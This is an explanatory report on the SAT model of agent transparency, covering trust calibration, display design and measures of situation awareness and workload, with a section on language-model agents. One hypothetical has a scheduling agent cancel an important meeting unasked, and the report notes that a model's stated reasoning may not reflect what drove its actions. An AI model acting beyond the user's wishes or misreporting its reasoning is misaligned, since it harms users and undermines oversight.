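# Situation-awareness-based agent transparency and language-model agents

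## What problem is agent transparency meant to solve?

Agent transparency is the degree to which an interface lets a person understand what an automated system intends, how well it is performing, what it plans and how it reasons. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have proposed several models of what a transparent interface should contain. One of the most widely used is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014) for the US Army Research Laboratory. Under SAT, an agent should show its human supervisor what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen.

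The difficulty that the model addresses is much older than the model. People are bad at supervising machines that nearly always work.

### Supervisory control and the automation conundrum

In supervisory control, a person oversees a system that acts by itself. A computer turns the valve or holds the wheel, using its own sensors and motors, while the person gives it goals, monitors it, works out what has gone wrong when something does, and steps in. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, on aircraft and ships, in urban rail, in undersea robotics and in the monitoring of hospital patients. These supervisors must absorb large amounts of information quickly and draw complicated inferences from it, and their decisions can have serious consequences.

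Human oversight of automation works only if the person notices the machine's errors and can still correct them. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, argued in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more automation a system contains, and the more reliable that automation is, the less its overseer knows about the situation and the less likely the overseer is to take over successfully when needed. She called this the automation conundrum.

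The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research written for the US Air Force, gives several reasons why people supervise automation poorly. Automation is partly meant to free people for other work, so they turn to that work and stop monitoring the automation. Someone who only oversees a process also knows less about its current state than someone who runs it by hand, and so takes longer to notice and understand a fault. Researchers call this being out of the loop. The supervisor isn't an independent check either, because people overseeing an automated aid become more likely to make a mistake when the aid recommends it. Skills also decay without use, so when the automation fails, a bored and out-of-practice supervisor suddenly has much more work to do.

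Despite the conundrum, a more reliable system can still be safer on average, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a system errs in 50 of every 1,000 actions and an attentive supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so that five get through. A better system errs once in 1,000 actions, but its supervisor has turned to other work and catches only one error in ten. About one error gets through, so the better system is safer on average. But its supervisor is nearly worthless as a safeguard, and if the remaining errors cluster in novel situations where mistakes do the most harm, the average hides the danger. Human-factors researchers describe a related pattern, the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results when it works properly but can worsen them when it fails.

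One remedy is to automate less. The National Academies committee found that people who keep part of a task know more about the situation than people who oversee a fully automated task, but generally not enough to solve the problem. Transparency instead leaves the automation in place and changes what the person can see of it. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call this a potential "free lunch" because the supervisor would regain some awareness without losing the benefits of automation. However, the National Academies committee notes that a more transparent display helps only once the person is paying attention to the system.

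### Situation awareness

Most research on transparency depends on a technical definition of the "awareness" that automation erodes. In 1988, Endsley defined situation awareness (SA) as a person's knowledge of a changing situation and divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation (SA Level 1), comprehending what they mean (SA Level 2), and projecting what they will do in the near future (SA Level 3). In her theory, each level builds on the one below.

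A driver on a motorway sees brake lights two cars ahead and a van in her mirror (SA Level 1). She understands that the traffic is slowing and that the van blocks the next lane (SA Level 2). She foresees that she will have to brake in a few seconds because she will have no room to swerve (SA Level 3). She could fail at any of these levels. She might not look up, she might mistake the brake lights for a brief tap on the brakes, or she might understand that the traffic is slowing but misjudge how soon she will have to brake.

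When the car controls its own speed, the driver still needs to know about the traffic, but she also needs to know about the car: whether its sensors have detected the slowing vehicle, whether it has classified the vehicle as an obstacle, and whether it is going to brake. An agent's display can supply this second kind of knowledge directly. The National Academies committee considers it critical to overseeing an AI system, and includes in it the system's current and projected performance and the information the system has. The committee also cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in a variety of fields, in which SA predicted how well people performed. It does not say how many studies looked for this link and failed to find it, so the figure is better evidence that the link exists than that it is dependable.

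Chen and colleagues took the three-level structure of their model from Endsley, and the names are easy to mix up. SA Level 2 refers to a person's knowledge, whereas SAT Level 2 refers to information that an agent displays. A display can meet every SAT requirement while the person in front of it has no situation awareness.

### Trust, complacency and workload

People need to know what a system is doing so they can decide whether to go along with it. Because nobody can check everything, that decision also depends on trust. In this literature, trust is an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in Automation*, the standard review of the subject, that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or its circumstances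 too unpredictable, for anyone to understand it completely.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual reliability, so that the person accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. Misuse is relying on automation when it is wrong, and disuse is refusing it when it is right. Chen and colleagues laid out the possible cases as follows.

| The agent is | The person | Result | State of trust |
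|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use | Calibrated |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse | Too low |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | Too high |
| Wrong | Overrides it and gets the correction right | Proper disuse | Calibrated |
| Wrong | Overrides it and gets the correction wrong | Error | Not classed as high or low |

The case in the last row is easy to forget: a person may rightly distrust the machine and still do no better than it did. The scheme is also a simplification, as Lee and See conceded of the distinction between misuse and disuse, because people often rely on automation partially.

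Disuse most often follows from false alarms. People take the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast. Misuse goes together with complacency, which is accepting an agent's output without adequate checking. Misuse leads to accidents through errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the automation raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the person follows the automation despite other evidence that it is wrong.

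Chen and colleagues want transparency to help people trust an agent as much as its reliability warrants, and they explicitly reject the aim of simply increasing trust. If an interface reveals that an agent is unreliable, it succeeds when the person trusts the agent less. In 2014 they predicted that better displays would lead to better-calibrated trust, then to better decisions about when to use the agent, and so to better performance. Research on explanations has since given a reason for doubt. The National Academies committee reports that an explanation can raise trust and encourage over-reliance even when it gives the person no meaningful new information. A display may likewise look informative and raise trust without making that trust more accurate.

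Transparency may also increase mental workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, since someone has to read it. They suggested that the agent could offset part of the increase by doing calculations that the person would otherwise do, such as estimating a plan's chance of success. Van de Merwe and colleagues gave reasons why transparency could either raise or lower workload. More information takes more effort to process, but a person who can see directly what an agent is doing no longer has to work it out from its behaviour. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on the design of the display as well as the amount of information it shows.

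### Seeing through and seeing into

The word "transparent" causes trouble because researchers use it in two nearly opposite senses. In the sense that van de Merwe and colleagues call "seeing-through", a transparent system is one that its user does not notice. For example, a surgeon or bomb-disposal officer working through a remote-controlled robot wants it to respond so quickly, and pass back sight and touch so faithfully, that it feels as if there were no robot in between. In the "seeing-into" sense, designers make the system visible so that the user can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

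The SAT model and the rest of this report use "transparency" in the "seeing-into" sense, where users can see how a system works. This aim can conflict with the other one, where the system goes unnoticed in use. For example, an assistant that works silently and presents only the finished result stays out of the user's way but doesn't show how it reached that result.

Outside human factors, transparency can also mean that a company discloses how it is organised, what data it used or how its algorithm works. Such disclosures may help a regulator or a buyer, but they do little for someone who has thirty seconds to decide whether to stop a machine.

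The National Academies committee separates display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, from explainability, which gives the reasons for an action, generally afterwards. The committee thinks people under time pressure will decide mainly by the display, while explanations will improve their general understanding of the system for next time. Some researchers doubt that busy operators can use much transparency in the moment, and would provide it in training and briefings beforehand and in reviews afterwards. The committee treats the question of timing as open. The answer probably differs between a pilot and someone who can wait a few hours before deciding on a proposed plan.

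### Language-model agents

The systems in these studies were mostly vehicles, robots and planning aids. Office workers and programmers now supervise a newer kind of system, the language-model agent. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. An agent is software in which such a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal.

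A language-model agent works in a loop. A surrounding program sends the model a text containing the user's goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a web search or a calendar. The model returns text, which may include a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. If it does, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again with everything so far. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a tool call, or when a person or a preset limit stops the run.

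*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant agent that has access to a user's calendar and email and is asked to organise a busy week. The agent might read Tuesday's appointments in one turn of its loop, move a routine one in the next, and then email the other people involved. The user may be happy with this but appalled when the agent cancels an important meeting in the same way.

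A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and results in such a run. It often also contains stated reasoning, which is text where the model gives reasons for its actions. Those reasons may or may not reflect what produced the actions. A trace can hold nearly everything the agent read and did without making the agent transparent in the "seeing-into" sense, because a person can have a log of four hundred entries open and still not know what the agent will do next.

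Someone who hands a week's scheduling to this assistant becomes the kind of supervisor that Sheridan and colleagues described in 1983, with the same reasons to stop monitoring the work. Asking the user to approve each step only partly solves this problem. Mirsky and colleagues observe that repeated requests burden people, and that passing a decision to a human achieves little if the human lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it.

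The problem clearly exists for language-model agents too, but it is less clear whether SAT suits them. Chen and colleagues built SAT around military machines, and their two worked examples are a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot and a planner for groups of unmanned vehicles. Many of the experiments are also military. van de Merwe and colleagues searched for controlled studies published up to January 2021 and kept 17, of which eight used SAT. Nine of the 17 were military, and the rest came from fields such as cars, aviation, civil defence and nuclear power. None involved a language-model agent.

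Language-model agents also differ technically from the soldiers' robot, whose planning program generates states, actions and events as separate items of data and passes events to the module that produces the display. A language-model agent does not have to store its goals and expectations this way, and much of what a display could show about them would be text that the model itself wrote. Mirsky and colleagues warn that guarantees for older agent designs may fail when an agent misreads language, lacks relevant information or uses a tool that has unexpected effects. Applying SAT to language-model agents therefore needs its own justification, and then tests with people who supervise such agents.

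## What does the SAT model say an agent should show?

In their Army definition, Chen and colleagues treat transparency as a property of the interface, separate from whether a particular operator understands the agent. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, instead defines it as the operator's awareness of what the agent is doing, how reliable it is and what it intends. On her definition, a display that nobody reads provides no transparency. The Army definition has a practical advantage because designers can turn it into a list of things to put on a screen.

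### The three levels and their sources

SAT Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes. SAT Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints and affordances the agent considered. An affordance is a feature of the situation that makes an action possible or easier, such as a clear line of sight. SAT Level 3 covers the consequences the agent expects, the chance of success or failure, and how uncertain these forecasts are.

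*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a later Army guide to such displays, uses a phone's navigation app as an example. The app draws a route (SAT Level 1), shows a slowdown as the reason for a detour (SAT Level 2) and gives an arrival time (SAT Level 3). It shows the driver which route came out best but not the trade-offs between routes, and it usually doesn't show how far off the arrival time could be.

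Besides Endsley's theory of SA, Chen and colleagues drew mainly on two sources. One was the beliefs-desires-intentions framework, described by Rao and Georgeff in 1995, which gave them a vocabulary for describing the agent. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the goals that motivate it, and intentions are the goals it has committed to pursuing. The agent updates its beliefs from sensors, messages and inference, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. For example, a supply robot might have the belief that a fallen tree blocks its path, the desires to arrive on time and save its battery, and the intention to go round the tree.

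The other source was John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review of trust and sorted what people need to know about automation into purpose, process and performance. An unmanned vehicle's purpose might be to look for threats along a route. Process is how its algorithm does this, for example whether it only watches an area or also identifies threats within a certain distance. Performance is how well it works, including the terrain where it tends to fail. In a 2012 talk, Lee argued that operators should see all three, together with their history, in a simplified form to avoid overwhelming them.

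The sources do not map one-to-one onto the levels. Cha and colleagues put desires and intentions in SAT Level 1 and beliefs in Level 2, and list purpose under both. They also note that the agent's uncertainty is an addition to Endsley's original account of SA.

### Can an operator do without a level?

Endsley's levels of SA build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat the SAT levels as separate aspects of transparency and say an operator may not need all of them. In their example, an operator under time pressure may need to know only the action the agent proposes (SAT Level 1) and the outcome it predicts (SAT Level 3).

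Suppose a planner proposes sending a drone by the northern route and predicts that it will arrive in six minutes. An operator with a few seconds to spare can compare that time with what the mission requires, and accept or refuse the plan. She doesn't have time to find out why the planner prefers the northern route, so she has to take the forecast on faith. If the planner left a no-fly zone out of its constraints, she can't detect the mistake from the arrival time alone.

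The argument is plausible, but the early experiments did little to test it. Bhaskara observes that researchers who added higher-level information to a display typically kept the lower-level information too. The experiments therefore rarely showed people a plan and its predicted outcome without the reasoning in between.

### When transparency should lower trust

Chen and colleagues want trust to match reliability, so they expect a transparent display to produce low trust in an unreliable agent, moderate trust in a somewhat reliable one and high trust in a perfectly reliable one.

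Several of the same researchers revised the model in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018). They write that transparency can sometimes raise people's trust in a less reliable agent, because the display shows when the agent is uncertain and people come to trust its ability to know its limits.

A hypothetical example shows how this can fit with calibrated trust. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 recommendations right and marks 40 of the 100 as uncertain. It is right on 58 of the 60 unmarked recommendations but only 12 of the 40 marked ones. The operator should trust the unmarked recommendations a great deal and the marked ones very little. If asked for one overall rating, she may well rate the agent higher than she did before it started marking recommendations, even though it makes just as many mistakes. The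 same rise in trust would be unjustified if the marks were random.

### Showing constraints

Lines on a map work well for physical constraints such as no-fly zones and impassable ground, but less well for abstract ones such as time and equipment. Kilgore and Voshell, whose designs Chen and colleagues reproduce, suggested using the vehicle icons to show the abstract ones. The vehicle that can reach the target soonest has the largest icon, and the opacity of each icon shows how well that vehicle suits the mission. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the closest vehicle can see that it lacks the right equipment. With a menu, she would have to open an entry and remember its figures after closing it.

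Fuel is shown in a similar way, with a grid of blocks standing for a full tank. Differently coloured sets of blocks show how much each planned task will use, and a bright red line marks the level at which the vehicle has to refuel. When the agent suggests a new plan, another set of blocks shows the fuel that plan would use, so the operator can see whether it would take the vehicle past the line.

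Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of icon laid over a map of possible routes for the robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. A "need" icon, such as a blue cell tower for signal strength, marks information the robot lacks. A hazard icon warns of something on the route that could harm the robot, such as rough ground that might make it overheat. An affordance icon, such as a green eye for an unobstructed view, marks something helpful.

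### Showing uncertainty

Uncertainty is harder to display because people misread probabilities. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. People also tend to take risks when a display describes a choice in terms of losses, and to play safe when it describes the same choice in terms of success.

Chen and colleagues say the literature is far from clear about the best way to show uncertainty. They advise considering ranges or confidence limits instead of single probabilities, and using graphics when people have to compare how uncertain things are. They also recommend special training for users in reading predictions, especially extreme values. For military situations, they recommend presenting the chance of mission success rather than the chance of failure.

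The last recommendation is questionable. Both wordings give the same information, so a designer who picks one is nudging the operator towards a particular attitude to risk. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of letting people judge the agent for themselves.

The advice to use graphics has some experimental support. In an air-traffic study that Chen and colleagues cite, colours and symbols showing the noise in an aircraft's speed and heading helped people more than the system's probability estimate, even when the system also explained the logic behind it. Drawing the projected path as well did not significantly increase accuracy. Cha and colleagues cite an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which people judged whether an icon meant something hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove). The researchers degraded the icons to show uncertainty, and people who saw only the degraded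 icons did better than people who also saw probabilities. Cha and colleagues add that a display can usefully mark an outcome as uncertain without giving a number, especially if it gives the reason, such as unknown road conditions.

Designers still lack shared conventions. In Kilgore and Voshell's design, a vehicle's opacity shows how fit it is for the mission. In a planner display that Cha and colleagues describe, a fainter vehicle is one whose capabilities or arrival time are uncertain. Someone used to the first display could easily mistake uncertainty in the second for unsuitability.

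### The Dynamic SAT model

The 2014 model describes what a display should contain but barely covers how those contents change during a mission. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues proposed the Dynamic SAT model to address this. It divides the agent's decision-making into goals and actions, reasoning, and projections, which correspond to the three SAT levels, and traces how a change in one affects the others.

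Their example is a self-driving vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. It chooses the tree first. This choice changes its reasoning, because the constraints that now matter are those on the way to the tree. It also changes its projections, which now include reaching the tree but not the sign. When the vehicle meets an obstruction, it has to reason about a new constraint, and its projected outcome changes again. They call these influences feed-forward loops.

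Feedback loops run in the opposite direction, from projections back to reasoning and goals. Once the vehicle has reached the tree, it uses what it learnt about the obstruction to reason about how to reach the sign, and picks a route that avoids the obstruction. On the way it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its state no longer matches its projection, so it has to plan again. It adopts the goal of getting out of the mud, which changes its reasoning and projections.

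A display designer therefore has to update the levels together. If a screen shows a new goal beside a forecast the agent made for the old one, it will mislead the operator, even though each item was accurate when it appeared. The agent's goals, reasoning and projections depend on one another, but a designer can still show only some of them if the operator does not need the rest.

In Dynamic SAT, transparency also runs in both directions. The person shares her own goals, reasoning and projections with the agent, and she can correct the agent's. The weather, the terrain and other outside factors influence the agent's decisions, but the human teammate has a "privileged loop": she can step in at any time to change the plan, question the reasoning or revise the expected outcome. Suppose the display shows that a plan satisfies constraints x, y and z. The operator knows from an intelligence report,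 which the agent doesn't have, that z is unimportant. She tells the agent to ignore z and gets a better plan. If the display had not listed the constraints, she might never have realised that a better plan was possible.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues therefore think that every part of a transparent display should accept corrections as well as present information. They also suggest that two-way communication could reduce information overload, because the person could say what she needs. In 2018 they had not yet tested a display that accepted corrections, and they said that the revised model applied best to agents that can learn from human input or at least understand it.

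The revised model also covers teamwork, meaning which tasks belong to the person, which belong to the agent, and which they share. A display could cover all three of the original levels and still leave this out. If the operator thinks the agent is watching for threats, but the agent's designers left that job to the operator, neither will be watching for them.

### Lyons' model of human-robot transparency

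The idea that an agent should make the division of labour clear came largely from Joseph Lyons, then at the US Air Force's research office. His *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013) gave a broader account of transparency a year before SAT appeared. Chen and colleagues drew on a follow-up by Lyons and Havig about the shared awareness and shared intent that people and machines need to work together.

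Lyons separates what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings from what it should convey about the person. The information about the robot and its surroundings falls into four "models":

- The intentional model covers why people built the robot and how it generally behaves towards them. If it can override a human order, users should know that this is possible, and when and why it would happen.
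- The task model covers the robot's current goals, progress, capabilities and errors. A rescue drone that hovers over one spot may look broken until its operator learns that it is checking a victim for signs of life.
- The analytical model covers how the robot reaches decisions in general. Someone who knows that it combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors can take over the navigation on hearing that an enemy has compromised the sensors.
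- The environment model covers what the robot has registered about terrain, weather, hostile forces and time limits.

The information about the person is divided into two models. The teamwork model covers the division of labour and the robot's current degree of autonomy. The human state model covers the person's mental, emotional and physical condition. A robot that detected that its operator was overloaded might offer to do more by itself until she recovered.

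The table compares what SAT and Lyons' account include.

| Information | SAT (2014) | Dynamic SAT (2018) | Lyons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current goals, plans and progress | SAT Level 1 | Included | Task model |
| Reasons for a particular action | SAT Level 2 | Included | Partly, in the task model |
| How the agent makes decisions in general | No separate place | No separate place | Analytical model |
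| Why people built it and how it treats them | No; "purpose" means the current goal | No separate place | Intentional model |
| Predicted outcomes | SAT Level 3 | Included | Mainly as expected reliability in a given setting |
| Who does what | Absent | Included | Teamwork model |
| The person's fatigue, stress or workload | Absent | No explicit place | Human state model |

The analytical model may be the most useful thing SAT lacks. SAT Level 2 gives the reasons for one action, and those reasons include only what the agent took into account. Knowing how the agent works in general helps a person notice that the reasons leave something out. In the sensor example, the operator learns about the sabotage from another source, and she can act on it only because she already knows that the robot depends on those sensors.

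Lyons would teach much of this in training rather than try to fit it all on a screen. He thinks training is crucial for understanding the robot's purpose and how it analyzes information, while displays suit information about tasks and surroundings that changes from moment to moment. He also urges caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because a deep understanding of the robot could significantly change how much people rely on it. This warning applies to much of the SAT research, in which many participants were university students.

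### The coactive model

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the job that a person and a robot do together, and analyses how each depends on the other. It uses "interdependence" for the relationships through which the partners manage these dependencies. The partners cannot do the job without meeting the "hard" dependencies, while the "soft" ones offer a chance to do it better.

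Meeting one dependency can create another. A guide dog can lead a blind person around obstacles, but someone then has to tell the dog where to go. A robot that takes over part of a job likewise creates new needs for communication, and a designer who looks only at the robot will miss some of them.

Johnson and colleagues argue that to support such relationships, designers have to attend to observability, predictability and directability, meaning that each partner should be able to see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next, and influence it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 2016 study by the US Defense Science Board, an advisory body, that named low observability, predictability, directability and auditability among the barriers to trusting autonomous systems.

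SAT Level 1 supplies much of what makes an agent observable, and Level 3 helps make it predictable. None of the three levels covers directability, even though Chen and colleagues (2014) list it, along with observability, among four features an interface should have to promote transparency. They describe it as letting operators change the agent's assumptions and guide its problem-solving. The three levels contain only information, so an agent could satisfy all three while giving the operator no way to stop it. The person's privileged loop in Dynamic SAT closes much of this gap.

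In practice, information and control can be hard to separate. Cha and colleagues include a robot route planner by Shaikh and Goodrich among their displays for SAT Level 2. The planner's user balances speed, stealth and safety. In one version, the user moves sliders that always add up to 100, so raising stealth lowers speed or safety. The user learns the trade-offs by moving the sliders.

The coactive approach also offers a method for working out what a particular job requires, whereas SAT provides a general list of information and designers must decide how much of it each operator needs.

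### Disagreement over what belongs to which level

Researchers do not agree on how to sort information into the SAT levels, and even the 2014 report is inconsistent. Chen and colleagues list an agent's history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. They present the fuel blocks as a display of constraints, under Level 2, although the blocks show how much fuel a plan is expected to use. They also assign the information the soldiers' robot lacks to Level 2, although missing information is a common cause of uncertainty, which belongs to Level 3.

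Some of this overlap is harmless because the same fact can serve different purposes. If a vehicle has 30% of its fuel left, that figure is part of its current state. It is also a reason if the agent chose a shorter route because of it, and the starting point for forecasting how much fuel will remain at the end. Similarly, an agent's record may both explain why it prefers a plan and indicate how likely the plan is to work. A designer can handle this overlap by asking what question the operator will use the information to answer.

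It causes more trouble when researchers compare experiments. The studies Bhaskara reviewed all increased transparency in steps, but the information added at each step varied between studies, and only three used SAT to define the steps. She replaced the original labels with her own scale, from low to very high transparency. Even then, "high" meant showing predicted outcomes in some studies, the agent's uncertainty in another, and the age of the agent's information in yet another.

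Army researchers also changed the level they assigned to some information. Cha and colleagues describe the first experiment on the soldiers' robot as treating map icons for enemy fire, rough ground and jammed communications as reasoning (SAT Level 2). In a later experiment on the same robot, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues put what the robot perceives of its environment in Level 1. The first planner experiment combined predictions with uncertainty information (U) in its top condition, and the second separated them.

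Two experiments may both find that adding SAT Level 2 helped people, even though one tested icons on a map and the other a sentence of explanation. To interpret such a result, a reader has to know what the researchers put on the screen.

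## How do researchers test whether a transparent display helps?

In a typical experiment, people work with the same simulated agent through two or more versions of its display, and researchers compare people's performance with each version. The measures they can use depend on the task. In a proposal task, the agent recommends something, such as which drone to send, and the person accepts or rejects it. In a monitoring task, the person only watches the agent act. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, six used proposal tasks and six used monitoring tasks. In the other five, people supervised an agent and sometimes had to take over from it.

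Proposal tasks give the clearest evidence because each decision is either right or wrong. Monitoring tasks produce few decisions that can be scored this way, so researchers rely more on measuring what the person knew, how hard she had to work and how much she trusted the agent.

### Scoring decisions

Chen and colleagues also translated their matrix of reliance decisions (agent right or wrong, person accepts or overrides) into the terms of signal detection theory, a method of measuring how well someone can tell a signal from noise. The signal here is a correct proposal. Accepting a correct proposal is a hit and overriding it is a miss. Accepting a wrong proposal is a false alarm and overriding it is a correct rejection. (This "false alarm" is the person's mistake, unlike the smoke detector's.)

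The theory doesn't account for people who reject a wrong proposal but then choose a wrong alternative. Experimenters can rule this case out by offering only two options. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), people chose between the agent's recommended plan and one alternative, so anyone who rejected wrong advice automatically picked the right plan.

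The hit rate is the share of right proposals that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong proposals that she accepts. Sensitivity, written d′, combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The formula assumes that each proposal gives the person an impression of how good it is, and that she accepts those that look better than some threshold. Right proposals look better on average than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages. Someone who can't tell right proposals from wrong ones accepts both at the same rate, so her d′ is zero.

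The following numbers are invented. Two people each judge 100 proposals, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted (hits) | 72 | 64 |
| Right proposals rejected (misses) | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong proposals accepted (false alarms) | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong proposals rejected (correct rejections) | 10 | 18 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |
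| False-alarm rate | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 2.12 |

Both people decide 82 cases correctly, but B is much better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. A accepts 82 proposals and B accepts only 66, so A relies on the agent more. Someone who accepted every proposal would make 80 correct decisions, only two fewer than A.

Suppose A became more cautious without getting better at spotting mistakes, and accepted only 64 of the right proposals, as B does. With d′ still at 1.28, A would accept about seven of the wrong ones, compared with B's two. A display that only makes people trust the agent more leads them to accept more right proposals and more wrong ones, while d′ stays the same. If their trust becomes better calibrated, d′ goes up.

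Researchers measure bias, the overall tendency to accept, separately. The usual measure, c, is minus half the sum of z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate), and it is negative for people who lean towards accepting. In the example, c is −0.64 for A and 0.22 for B.

d′ can rise without people catching more of the agent's mistakes. When Tatasciore and colleagues made their display more transparent, both d′ and the bias towards accepting increased. The hit rate rose from about 86% to 91%, but people still rejected only a little over 70% of the wrong proposals. If the supervisor is meant to be a safeguard, that rejection rate matters more than d′.

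d′ also doesn't show which person would be better at a particular job, because that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong proposal does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, A's mistakes do three times as much harm in total as B's. But A does better if rejecting a right proposal does three times as much harm as accepting a wrong one, as it might when delay is dangerous.

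Calculating d′ is also awkward when someone accepts every proposal, because both rates are then 1 and z(1) is infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues use a standard correction, which replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of proposals of that kind. With 80 right and 20 wrong proposals, someone who accepts all 100 gets a corrected d′ of about 0.54, despite not distinguishing right proposals from wrong ones at all. Small differences in d′ therefore mean little when an experiment contains few wrong proposals.

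This gives experimenters a reason to use fairly unreliable agents. Tatasciore and colleagues used one that was wrong a quarter of the time, partly to get enough data. An agent that erred once in 100 proposals would give each participant only one mistake to catch. Researchers therefore learn least from these experiments about very reliable agents, which the automation conundrum makes hardest to oversee.

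### Measuring situation awareness

The best-tested measure of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *Situation Awareness Measurement*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, describes the general procedure. Researchers stop a simulation at a random moment and blank the screens, and the participant answers questions on a computer about the situation at that moment. The researchers can then compare the answers with what was really happening.

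Someone supervising three drones might have to say which one has the least fuel (SA Level 1), whether it can still finish its task (SA Level 2) and which drone will reach its target first (SA Level 3). Researchers have to analyse the job first to find out what a supervisor needs to know, and each question needs an answer they can check.

With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people instead rate themselves after the task. In its short form, they rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they could supply, and how well they understood the situation. Their score is understanding plus supply minus demand. SART is quick and cheap to run, and it doesn't interrupt the task. However, someone who never noticed that a drone had lost its radio link has no reason to lower her rating for understanding.

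In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 systematic reviews covering 38 ways of measuring SA and concluded that self-ratings mainly show how confident people are in their own awareness. This would explain why one experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found that transparency improved SA when measured with SAGAT but not with SART, which is a self-rating. If the two disagree, SAGAT is the better guide to what people knew. The SART result can still be useful, since a supervisor who wrongly believes she understands the situation is less likely to check it again.

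Moens and colleagues found by far the most evidence for SAGAT, but all the evidence for its validity came from Endsley's own reviews. This is less worrying because those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. In one of the reviews, SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the procedure properly. These figures may be too high, because researchers may be less likely to publish studies in which SAGAT detected no difference.

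Researchers often shorten the procedure, but Moens and colleagues advise stopping the task at least two or three times, at unpredictable moments, and asking about 10 to 15 questions each time. Researchers should also score each level of SA separately, since a single total could hide that a display helps people predict what will happen but distracts them from what is happening now.

Questions can also change the SA they are meant to measure. A participant asked about fuel, for example, may watch it more closely for the rest of the session. Moens and colleagues found evidence that the interruptions do not harm performance or raise workload, but they think more research is needed on whether the interruptions alter SA itself.

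SAGAT also requires a task that researchers can pause. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used it with six professional drone pilots on a simulated building inspection, but researchers could not safely pause a real emergency. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) has people answer questions while they work, but Moens and colleagues report that it is less sensitive than SAGAT. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested brain recordings as an alternative that would not interrupt the task.

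Suppose that in a transparency experiment, one group's display shows that a drone will land with 20% of its fuel left, and the other group's does not. If SAGAT then includes a question about how much fuel the drone will have when it lands, the first group will do better simply because they could read the answer. That is a real gain in knowledge, but it doesn't show that they understood the agent better or would have noticed a mistake in its forecast. Questions whose answers aren't shown directly on either display are a stronger test.

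Researchers need to measure both SA and task performance, because better SA does not guarantee better decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two.

### Measuring workload

Workload matters partly because busy people lose track of the situation. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that SA fell by about 20% as workload rose in an experiment where people used unmanned vehicles to carry out an inspection. A display that takes a lot of effort to read could undermine the awareness it is meant to support.

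The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Salmon and colleagues called the most widely used and validated measure at the time of their review. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers combine the six ratings into one score, but the separate ratings can show which of them account for a change in that score. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency raised the score mainly by raising the physical demand rating, although the extra work was reading text. The experimenters suggested that people had counted reading as physical effort.

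A single workload rating at the end can miss brief peaks. Tatasciore and colleagues instead gave people five seconds after every decision to rate their workload from 1 to 10.

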